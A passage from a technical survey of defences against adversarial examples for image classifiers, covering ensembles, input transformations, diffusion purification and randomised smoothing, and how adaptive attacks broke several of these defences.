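| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists and generalist | MNIST | 1.38 | not tested | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-10, full feature squeezing looks weaker than its colour reduction step alone, but this is probably an artefact of the attacks. A change that passes the full check will nearly always fool the classifier on the colour-reduced copy too, so the attack on colour reduction alone must have missed smaller changes that would have worked.

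The detectors failed together because attacks on one often worked on the others. Of the examples that evaded a detector trained on the network's internal layers, 51% also evaded one trained on the images themselves, and 92% evaded one based on statistics of the last hidden layer. Examples made to evade that last detector evaded the other two far less often, 18% and 21% of the time. Combining the detectors forced attackers to make changes about 60% larger, but people still could not see them.

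### Training the members to differ

If separately trained classifiers share weaknesses, a developer can train them together and penalise similarity between them. The methods for doing this differ mainly in which kind of similarity they penalise.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, work on the probabilities that the networks give to wrong labels. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), minimises

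Σₖ L(fₖ(x), y) − α · H(F) − β · log det(MᵀM).

The first term is the ordinary loss of every network. F is the average of the networks' probabilities, and H(F) is its entropy, which grows as the probability spreads over more labels. Each column of M contains one network's probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled to length 1. With two networks, the determinant is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the columns. It equals 1 if the networks assign probability to entirely different wrong labels and 0 if they assign it to the same ones in the same proportions.

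The entropy term is necessary because, without it, the best solution gives the true label a probability of 1 and leaves none to distribute among the wrong labels. With it, three networks classifying a picture of a dog would ideally each spread their remaining probability over three of the nine wrong labels, with no overlap. If a change to the picture pushes one network towards "cat", the others should then have their remaining probability on other wrong labels.

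On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues reported that ADP raised the accuracy of a three-network ensemble under PGD from 6.6% to 30.4% at a budget of 0.02, and that clean accuracy also rose slightly. But their PGD attack took only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues broke ADP in 2020, along with twelve other defences, and the only change to the attack that they list for ADP is to optimise the loss with better-chosen methods and settings. ADP arranges the networks' outputs on the training images, but does not constrain them elsewhere within the perturbation budget, where the attacker searches.

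The gradient alignment loss of Kariyappa and Qureshi addresses the attack more directly. It penalises the cosine between the input gradients of each pair of networks,

cos(∇ₓLᵢ, ∇ₓLⱼ),

so that a step that harms one network does less to the others. The linear example shows one limit of this idea, since a cosine of zero gave no ℓ∞ protection at all. Another limit is that a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an image. Two networks can have perpendicular gradients at the image itself and nearly parallel ones a few steps away.

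*TRS* (2021) tries to close that gap by also making each network smoother, so that its gradient changes less from point to point. For N networks, the training loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x), y) + 2/(N(N−1)) · Σᵢ﹤ⱼ L_TRS(fᵢ, fⱼ, x, δ).

The second part averages a penalty over all pairs of networks. The penalty has separate weights for the similarity of their gradients and the lack of smoothness.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argue that differences in outputs or gradients are poor stand-ins for differences in vulnerability, and measure vulnerability itself. They build on the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that networks learn fragile but useful patterns. After ordinary training of every network, each further training step runs as follows:

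1. Take a batch of images x, and a second random batch xₛ with labels yₛ.
2. For each network j, use PGD to alter xₛ within the budget until one of j's internal layers responds to it almost as it does to x. The result still looks like xₛ, but network j sees x in it.
3. Train every other network i to give these altered images their visible label yₛ.

Network i therefore minimises

Σⱼ≠ᵢ L(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), yₛ),

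where x′ⱼ is the image altered for network j. This resembles adversarial training, but a network never trains on attacks against itself. It can satisfy the loss by relying on fragile patterns that the other networks do not use, which costs less clean accuracy than giving up fragile patterns altogether.

Yang and colleagues report that attacks hardly transfer between the resulting networks and that adding more networks improves robustness. Their claim concerns attackers who work from a substitute model. An attacker with all the weights can still exploit each network's own weaknesses, so Yang and colleagues add adversarial training to protect against that attacker.

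Error-correcting codes make the members different by giving them different tasks. Each class receives a string of ones and zeros, each network predicts one digit of the string, and the ensemble picks the class whose string is closest to the predictions. If any two strings differ in at least seven places, an attacker has to change at least four of the predicted digits. One such ensemble, the one that computed log(exp(y)), was among the thirteen broken defences. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) still find such ensembles more robust than ordinary ones under adaptive attacks, and improve them further with a form of adversarial training. They also observe that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

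### One classifier per transformation

*ATHENA* (2020) makes its classifiers differ by training each one on a differently transformed copy of the training set, for example rotated, compressed or blurred. To classify a new image, it applies every transformation, gives each classifier its own version, and combines their outputs by voting or averaging.

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied an ensemble of this kind with 72 transformations. They separated the transformations an attacker can undo exactly, such as flips, shifts and quarter turns, from those that lose information, such as blurring or compression.

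To attack the members with reversible transformations, Liao and colleagues first found the member whose adversarial examples fooled the most others. They created adversarial examples against that member alone, reversed its transformation, and gave the resulting images to the whole ensemble. PGD examples transferred between members 59.7% of the time on average, and the attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 32.6%. Some other attack methods, including DeepFool, had little effect this way. But DeepFool cut the ensemble's accuracy to about 20% when Liao and colleagues computed a change for every member and merged the changes.

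Ensembles with irreversible transformations kept about 50% accuracy under PGD. Adding more such members made little difference, so Liao and colleagues attribute the robustness to the loss of information rather than to the number of classifiers. But information loss may protect less than this result suggests, because they could not project changes back through an irreversible transformation and tested with transferred examples instead. An attacker using BPDA, which treats such a step as if it returned its input unchanged, might do considerably better.

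### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined nearly all these ideas in a single network and for a few months appeared to rival the best adversarial training. Its design was inspired by the small movements of the human eye, which never sees quite the same picture twice. The defence has three parts.

The first is a multi-resolution input. The system shrinks a CIFAR-10 image to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels, enlarges the copies again, and stacks them with the full-size version. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network classifies the stack at once.

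The second part uses the network's internal layers, with a simple linear classifier at each layer making its own prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer misclassify a dog as a car, most earlier layers still predict "dog". Attacks on early layers also left the middle and late layers mostly unaffected. They took this as a sign that the layers could protect one another. But each of these attacks targeted a single layer, so the experiment did not test whether one change could fool most layers at once.

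The third part is a voting rule called CrossMax, which stops one overconfident layer from deciding the result. Suppose that two layers see a frog and an attacker has made a third one certain of a ship:

| Layer | Frog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C (fooled) | 1 | 20 | 0 |

An ordinary average gives "ship" the highest score, 8.3 against 3.3 for "frog". CrossMax does the following:

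1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores. Layer C becomes −19, 0, −20.
2. For each label, subtract the highest remaining score in any layer. The "truck" column becomes −2, 0, −17.
3. For each label, take the median over the layers, or the third-highest score when the layers belong to one network.

The medians are 0 for "frog", −1 for "ship" and −2 for "truck", so the frog wins.

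Fort and Lakshminarayanan applied this to a large network, combined three such networks with CrossMax again, and tested the result with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. At a budget of 8/255, they reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without any adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%. With some adversarial training added, their system reached 78% and 51%. Their CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 test images.

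They had another argument that masking was not a problem. When they altered an image to make the system assign it to a particular class, the changes often looked like that class to people, as they do with genuinely robust networks. This suggested that the gradients were informative.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found severe gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an image showed tall spikes, which mostly disappeared when they held the random choices fixed. They also ran Zimmermann and colleagues' test, which uses planted adversarial examples. A competent attack should succeed on this test at least 95% of the time, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

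CrossMax was the other cause of masking. Each label's final score is one layer's score minus two maxima, so the gradient leaves out most of the layers, and the ones it includes change whenever the layers' ranking changes. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with an ordinary average, attacked that version, and then gave the resulting images to the real defence. The table shows how each addition lowered accuracy. The copies they attacked, which they had trained with the published code, scored slightly lower than the best published system.

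| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version with an ordinary average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, combined with an attack based on Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

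These figures come from 100 test images and varied by about two points between runs, far too little to make the original claim true. The defence still provides some robustness, but much less than adversarial training does. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced changes that people could interpret and proved only slightly robust.

The first version of their report had put accuracy near zero because of a bug. The attack was supposed to change each pixel by at most 8/255, but it ran in up to 20 rounds and applied that limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reproduced the effect. The largest pixel change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255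 after 20. Changes of that size can obscure the picture with noise. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024 and published the corrected results above. Their new attack saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program then tests those images against the original defence and data.

Fort maintains that the defence is better than even the corrected figures suggest. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, a stronger version that used 54 layers kept over 20% accuracy against an attack that stayed within the budget, which is more than 13.6% but less than half the original claim. He also showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the defence, a house it classified as a road and a sea it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people made the same mistakes. This fits the finding that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer show their class, although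 two images are too few to show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues saw recognisable changes in some of their own examples but not in others.

### Choosing a classifier at random

An ensemble can also pick one member at random for each image instead of combining them all. The attacker then has to choose a change without knowing which classifier will process it. Pinot and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters* (2020) that, under mild conditions on the data, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture performs better. They also reported large experimental gains over adversarial training.

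How much a mixture can gain follows from counting images. Let two classifiers have robust accuracies r₁ and r₂, and choose each half the time:

- If neither classifier can be fooled on an image, the mixture is always right.
- If only one can be fooled, the attacker fools that one, and the mixture is right half the time.
- If both can be fooled but no single change fools both, the mixture is again right half the time.
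- If a single change fools both, the mixture is always wrong.

Adding these up gives a robust accuracy of (r₁ + r₂)/2 + s/2, where s is the share of images on which an attacker can fool either classifier alone but not both at once. With two classifiers at 50% and s at 10%, the mixture reaches 55%. If s is zero, the mixture's robust accuracy is only the average of its members' and can be lower than that of the better one.

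A weak attack makes s look large. Attacks on randomized classifiers usually follow the gradient averaged over the random choices. If two classifiers have opposite gradients, the average is zero and the attack makes no progress, even though fooling either one would work half the time. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that PGD adapted in this way overestimates the robustness of random ensembles. Their own attack goes through the classifiers one at a time and looks for changes that raise the chance of an error. Random ensembles were more vulnerable to this attack than ordinary adversarially trained networks.

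### Mixing a robust classifier with an accurate one

A mixture can have a more modest aim, which is to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Let g be an accurate but fragile classifier and h a robust one, and let the system output the probabilities

(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x).

In the worst case, an attacker makes g assign probability 1 to a wrong label. The mixture still classifies the image correctly if h's probability for the true label exceeds its probability for every other label by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 when α = 0.8. On clean images, g can correct h's mistakes wherever h has low confidence.

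Robust classifiers often have low confidence even when they are right. MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the robust classifier's scores before mixing them with those of an accurate classifier. The function widens the gap between the robust classifier's top two scores most where it is already confident, and it tends to be more confident when it is right. Neither network needs retraining. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues reported that clean accuracy rose by 7.86 points while robust accuracy, measured under attacks designed for the mixture, fell by 0.87 points. Only the robust classifier provides protection, since the accurate one adds nothing to robustness.

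In a mixture of experts, an extra network, called a gate, sets the weight of each classifier, or expert, separately for each image. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, combine nine experts of the same design. They first train one on clean images, four on one-step attacks and four on PGD attacks, and then train all nine together with the gate. They attack the gate and all the experts jointly, which is the right target, and report 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 100 steps of PGD.

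The 64% is weak evidence of robustness, because the same attack also left undefended networks with much of their accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 with no defence kept 37% accuracy, and seven other undefended networks kept between 38% and 46%. A working PGD attack reduces the accuracy of such networks to almost zero. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one point, so something other than the number of steps is making the attack fail. Until that problem is found, we can't tell how much of the 64% reflects real robustness.

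### Adversarial training for the whole ensemble

If a joint attack is the threat, a developer can train on joint attacks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, run PGD against the average output of three networks and train each network on the result. Their method, CEAT, gives extra weight to images on which the other two disagree, because the third network then decides the outcome. When it trains network a, it multiplies a penalty on the difference between a's outputs for the clean and altered image by

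exp(μ · |h_b − h_c|),

where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other two networks give to the true label. If they agree, the factor is close to 1. If one is certain and the other has given up, it approaches exp(μ), about 148 for μ = 5.

The table compares CEAT on CIFAR-10 with adversarially trained versions of the earlier methods, at a budget of 0.031.

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
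|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment loss | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| CEAT | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

Adding CEAT's penalty to the other methods also helped them. For example, it raised ADP's accuracy under AutoAttack to 43.0%. These ensembles have real robustness, but adversarial training could account for most of it. The comparison includes no single network trained in the same way, so how much the extra networks contribute is unclear. By 2020, one large adversarially trained network had already reached 57.2% without extra images. The networks may differ in size, but it is hard to recommend three networks on robustness alone when a single network scores higher.

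### E-SMAD and the choice of attacks

New ensemble defences are still published with the kind of test that misled evaluators in 2019. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains three "student" networks to imitate one "teacher". Before the students learn from the teacher's scores, the method divides the score for each label by a number called a temperature, which makes the scores less extreme. The true label always gets the lowest temperature, and the other temperatures are randomly assigned to the remaining labels, in a different arrangement for each student. The system averages the students' scores.

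They tested it with four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, BIM, PGD with ten steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that alters the answer. For the first three they used a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual for CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 with the highest temperatures, 20 to 29.

| Attack | Teacher | Average student alone | Three students together |
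|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 90.8% | 36.4% | 34.9% |
| BIM | 99.5% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| PGD | 99.5% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

Combining the students made almost no difference. Any protection comes from how each student was trained, and it looks like gradient masking. PGD succeeded more than twice as often as BIM, although both had the same budget, step size and number of steps, and they normally differ only in PGD's random starting point. A random start should not help that much if the gradient at the image is useful. Training at high temperatures probably makes the scores very large, which drives the gradient of the usual loss towards zero, as multiplying all the scores by ten did in the earlier example. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the scores themselves and succeeded every time.

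Naseem and colleagues call the attacks white-box but do not say whether they followed the gradient of the averaged scores or attacked the students separately. They used neither AutoAttack nor an attack designed to break the defence. Their claim of strong robustness therefore rests mainly on results against the two weakest attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it does not hold against the strongest attack they ran.

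### Ensembles with a guarantee

Voting is a more reliable defense when each classifier has a certificate, a proof that no change within the attacker's budget alters its answer on a given image. If two of three classifiers are certified to give the correct label, no joint attack can change the majority vote, because the certificates cover every change the attacker could make.

Suppose each of three classifiers has a certificate for the correct label on 60% of the test images. If they all cover the same images, their majority vote is also guaranteed to be correct on 60%. If their coverage is independent, the guarantee covers 64.8%. Other patterns of overlap could put it anywhere from 40% to 90%. The arithmetic of the opening example is valid here because the attacker cannot influence which images have certificates. But networks trained on the same data probably certify many of the same easy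 images, which would keep the gain small.

Randomised smoothing makes an ensemble out of a single network. It adds fresh noise to many copies of the image, often around a thousand, and takes a vote over the network's answers. The size of the majority determines how large a change to the image the answer can provably withstand. This certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the vote is only a sample. Zhang and colleagues count randomised smoothing among the few approaches that have held up, but classifying one image takes about a thousand times as much computation as a single pass through the network.

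## Can the perturbation be removed before the input is classified?

One defense computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x), where g is an input transformation meant to remove the perturbation. This is attractive because a developer can add g to an existing classifier without having to predict the attack. Even simple transformations work well against attackers who don't know about them. But f(g(x)) is itself a classifier with its own weaknesses, and an attacker who knows g can search for perturbations that g doesn't remove. Most transformations that first seemed strong have failed against such attacks.

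### Five simple transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, compared five transformations on ImageNet:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 image, enlarges them, and averages the classifier's answers.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds every brightness value to one of eight levels.
- JPEG compression describes each small block of the image as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns, then stores the rapidly varying ones coarsely. This discards faint detail.
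- Total variation minimisation drops about half the pixel values at random and builds the smoothest image that roughly fits the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs.

Total variation minimisation looks for the image z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

The mask M is 1 for every value kept and 0 for every value dropped. The symbol ⊙ multiplies value by value, so the first term keeps z close to the kept values. TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and reducing it smooths out small variations, which should include the attacker's. The number λ, 0.03 in these experiments, sets the strength of the smoothing.

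Quilting uses a database of a million patches, each 5 by 5 pixels, from the ImageNet training images. For each part of the input, it finds the most similar patches, picks one, and joins neighbouring patches where the seams are least visible. The result contains no pixels modified by the attacker, but the attacker can still influence which patches the algorithm picks.

Guo and colleagues mainly tested defences against attackers who knew the network but not the transformation. Cropping let an ordinary network classify 40–60% of the altered images correctly, compared with at most 76% of clean ones. Total variation minimisation and quilting reached 30–40%. Retraining the network on transformed images helped a great deal, and with quilting the retrained network withstood 80–90% of attacks made for the original network. When the attacker targeted the retrained network instead, still without knowing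 the transformation, the network classified up to half the images correctly with the best defences. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction did poorly in that test.

Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation and quilting to resist better-informed attackers too, because both are random and hard to differentiate. Averaging over random choices was designed to overcome the first obstacle, and BPDA the second. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the reported accuracy of over 60% for the strongest defences, against changes whose ℓ2 length was 1% of the image's. They then used averaging to attack cropping, BPDA to attack bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both techniques to attack total variation minimisation and quilting. With changes of the same size, the accuracy of the strongest defence fell to 0%, and every attack produced the label the attacker had chosen.

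### Why rounding doesn't help

Bit-depth reduction fails for an arithmetic reason. It rounds each input value to one of eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1), which are about 0.143 apart. Rounding switches from one level to the next at a threshold between them, so there are seven thresholds.

Suppose an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, wants to raise a brightness value. If the value is more than 0.031 below the next threshold, rounding erases the change. If it is closer, the change carries it across and rounding lifts it by a whole level. When values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the share that can cross is 7 × 0.031, or about 22%. The average gain is therefore

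0.22 × 0.143 = 0.031,

the same as with no defence. Rounding erases 78% of the changes but makes the rest more than four times as large. The number of levels makes no difference, as long as they are further apart than the budget, because fewer levels mean fewer thresholds but bigger jumps.

In the earlier linear example, the attack would still lower the score by 0.96 on average, and the drop would typically vary by only about 0.03 from image to image. The attacker wouldn't need to know about the rounding, since the usual attack already moves every value in the direction that lowers the score.

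Rounding helps if the values are far from the thresholds. In a purely black-and-white image, every value is 0.071 from the nearest threshold, so rounding completely removes a change of 0.031. This is why rounding worked in the example by Schmidt and colleagues, where every value was +1 or −1. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so a change of 0.031 can always push some of them across a threshold.

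### A barrage of random transformations

Raff and colleagues introduced the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) in 2019. It combines many weak transformations, picking several at random for each image and applying them in a random order with random settings. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the options include JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise, colour changes and denoising. Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences on ImageNet.

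Their attack averaged over the random choices. For transformations that have no gradients, they trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and used the networks' gradients instead.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and tested other ways of computing the gradient. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

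| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Mostly from imitation networks, as in the original test | 52.3% |
| As if every transformation returned its input unchanged | 36.5% |
| Exact where possible, from imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

The attack worked less well with the imitation networks than when it ignored the transformations. Each pixel in a network's output depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but cropping can move part of a picture much further than that. The attack also had to pass its gradient through several imitations in a row, so one bad imitation could spoil the result.

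Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest possible defence of this kind. They used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly each of 33 differentiable transformations was applied. On Imagenette, this defence kept 70.8% accuracy under the standard averaging attack and 85.5% under AutoAttack combined with averaging. A new attack with a better loss and a better optimiser reduced the defence's accuracy to 6.3%. A high score under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a random defence works, even when the attack averages over the randomness.

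### Hiding the transformation behind a key

An attacker can sample the random choices of a defence like BaRT, but cannot sample a secret key. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, divide each image into small blocks, scramble every block in the same way, and train the network on scrambled images. A block of 4 by 4 pixels in three colours has 48 values, and they scramble these in one of three ways:

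- Pixel Shuffling rearranges all 48 values in an order set by the key.
- Bit Flipping inverts half of them, turning dark into bright, and the key determines which half.
- FFX Encryption replaces half of them with encrypted values, and the key again determines which half.

On CIFAR-10, the encrypted version scored 92.3% on clean images and 91.5% under PGD at 8/255, far above any adversarially trained network. The attacker in this test had the network's weights and knew the algorithm, but had to use a wrong key.

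The result depends on two assumptions about secrecy. One is that the attacker can't work out the key. This proved false for Bit Flipping. AprilPyone and Kiya started with a random guess at the key, swapped two of its entries at a time, and kept each swap that made the network more accurate on a batch of 128 images. After ten rounds, PGD with the guessed key succeeded on 77.8% of images. The same search failed against the other two versions, where attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. If a key leaks, the developer has to retrain the network with a new one.

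The other assumption is that the attacker never sees an answer computed with the correct key. This is unrealistic for an online service that scrambles its users' images itself, because it computes every answer with that key.

Later that year, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested Pixel Shuffling without this assumption. Three black-box attacks that only queried the classifier succeeded on 98.9% to 99.9% of protected images. In the earlier tests, where attackers had to query the classifier with their own key, two of these attacks had succeeded on at most 3% of images.

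The proposed remedy is a vote among nine networks with different keys, where only one network shows its probabilities to users. This reduced the three attacks' success rates to below 9%. But all three attacks rely on probabilities, and the network that shows them has only one of the nine votes. The test therefore doesn't show how well the system would resist attackers who use only the final label.

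### Learning a correction

A developer can also train a network to repair each image. *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples* (2021) observes that some rotation, shift or change of size often restores the correct label. Choosing one at random doesn't work, because a single random transformation reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.5% to 37.0%. The method therefore uses stored adversarial examples, made against a fixed classifier, to train a network that adjusts each image and then chooses a suitable transformation.

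Repairing the images worked well against attackers who ignored the repair network, with accuracy of 91.1% under ten-step PGD and 92.3% under the fast gradient sign method. The 92.3% is suspicious because it is higher than the 90.4% on clean images. The fast gradient sign method normally uses the true label to choose its changes, so the repair network may have learned to infer the label from them. The linear example of stored adversarial examples showed the same danger.

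The paper also reports that, in a white-box test on CIFAR-100, running 100 steps of PGD against the repair network and classifier together reduced accuracy to at most 0.03%. A learned g gives the attacker another neural network to exploit, and this one is easy to differentiate.

### Diffusion purification

The diffusion models that generate extra training images can also clean an image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure, which works as follows:

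1. Choose a noise level t*, well below the level at which the picture would disappear.
2. Shrink the input x slightly and add random noise, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · η. Here η is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t*, removing a little noise at each step, until a clean image remains.
4. Give that image to an ordinary classifier.

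The added noise is meant to cover the attacker's changes, so that the diffusion model removes both. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images get closer as noise increases. But noise also hides the image's content, and with too much noise the model may reconstruct a different object. *LightPure* (2024) puts the useful amount at 7.5% to 15% of the steps needed to turn an image completely into noise.

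The noise alone doesn't protect the classifier. Diffusion models usually scale brightness from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 becomes 0.063. With α = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the attacker's change to each value. But random changes mostly cancel out, while the attacker's changes add up. Over the 3,072 values of the linear example, the attack would still move the score about ten times as far as the noise typically would. The protection therefore depends on whether the model removes the attacker's coordinated pattern when it rebuilds the image.

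Nie and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is at least as large as the attacker's change and grows with t*. It therefore limits the damage purification can do, but doesn't prove that purification removes an attack.

Attacking DiffPure requires a gradient through many runs of the diffusion network, and storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues instead solved a second equation that recovers the gradient using a fixed amount of memory. This gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors are small. With this method, they reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack up to 5.44 percentage points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. The advantage was up to 36 points against types of attack not used in training.

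These first scores are upper bounds on robustness, and probably loose ones. DiffPure is random, and AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of another random defence, built by Sitawarin and colleagues. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-evaluates this family of defences and treats the amount of noise as the essential choice, since too little leaves the perturbation in place. RobustBench generally excludes random defences, so its leaderboard doesn't provide a standard comparison for them.

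### Noise with a certificate

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image mentioned earlier, gives protection that doesn't depend on which attacks someone has tried. In the standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, and p is above 50%, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

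R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance d from the image, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of the conversion above. A measured probability p therefore corresponds to a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so for any other shape with the same p, the attacker needs a change at least this large.

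With σ = 0.25, a probability of 90% certifies a radius of 0.32, and a probability of 99% certifies 0.58, just above the usual ℓ2 test budget of 0.5. The usual ℓ∞ budget is much harder to cover, because on CIFAR-10 it allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. With σ = 1, a probability of 96% would be enough, but noise that strong is as large as a pixel's whole range and obscures most of the picture.

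The system has to estimate p by classifying many copies. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n). For 1,000 copies this bound is 99.3%, which gives a maximum certified radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. For 100,000 copies it is 99.993%, which gives 0.95. A hundred times as much computation therefore increases the maximum certified radius by only about half.

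The proof holds for any classifier, so a developer can put a denoising network between the noise and the classifier without invalidating the certificate. If denoising makes the labels more consistent across noisy copies of the input, p rises and the certificate grows. The first stages of this system are much like diffusion purification, but the vote over many noisy copies adds a guarantee.

### Noise followed by a filter

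In June 2026, Stalder and colleagues reported a cheaper combination with no certificate. They add Gaussian noise to an image and then apply a bilateral filter many times. The filter replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of its neighbours q:

I′(p) = (1/W) · Σ_q I(q) · G_s(‖p − q‖) · G_r(|I(p) − I(q)|).

The weight G_s is smaller for distant neighbours, and G_r is smaller for neighbours that differ greatly in brightness or colour. The filter therefore smooths flat areas but leaves sharp edges mostly intact. W makes the weights add up to 1.

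Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filtering fail against differently shaped regions of wrong answers. Noise is likely to move an adversarial image out of a thin region, but not out of a thick one. An ideal filter pulls an altered image back towards the original, which fails when the wrong region reaches very close to the original. They tested both steps on a small CIFAR-10 network, applying them during training as well as at test time. The attacks could change an image by up to about 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm or 0.51 in ℓ2 norm.

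| Preparation of the image | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ∞ attack with averaging | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |

With filtering alone, the classifier had almost no accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, but adding filtering to noise raised accuracy by 11 points. The gain from using both exceeded the sum of their separate gains for four of the six attacks and disturbances tested. On a ten-class set of larger ImageNet photographs, noise alone did about as well as the combination.

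The averaging column shows that much of the apparent robustness came from a weak attack. Averaging the gradient over just two random draws and taking more steps cut the combination's accuracy from 36.5% to 18.9%. More draws might lower it further.

The method did much better when combined with adversarial training. The table compares the largest network with two networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained without noise or filtering. Those two are deterministic, so averaging would not change their scores.

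| Network | Generated training images | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, no noise or filter | 150 million | 93.04% | 71.41% | not needed |
| Same design, noise and filter | 50 million | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| Larger network, no noise or filter | 500 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | not needed |

Under standard AutoAttack, the new system beats the larger network by 0.6 points. With averaging, which is the appropriate test for a random defence, it falls 0.7 points behind the larger network but stays 1.6 points ahead of the network with the same design, after training on a third as many generated images. The saving in computation is a stronger result than the accuracy. Training took about 35% of the computation used for the larger network, and the noise and filter add less than 0.1% to the computation needed to classify an image.

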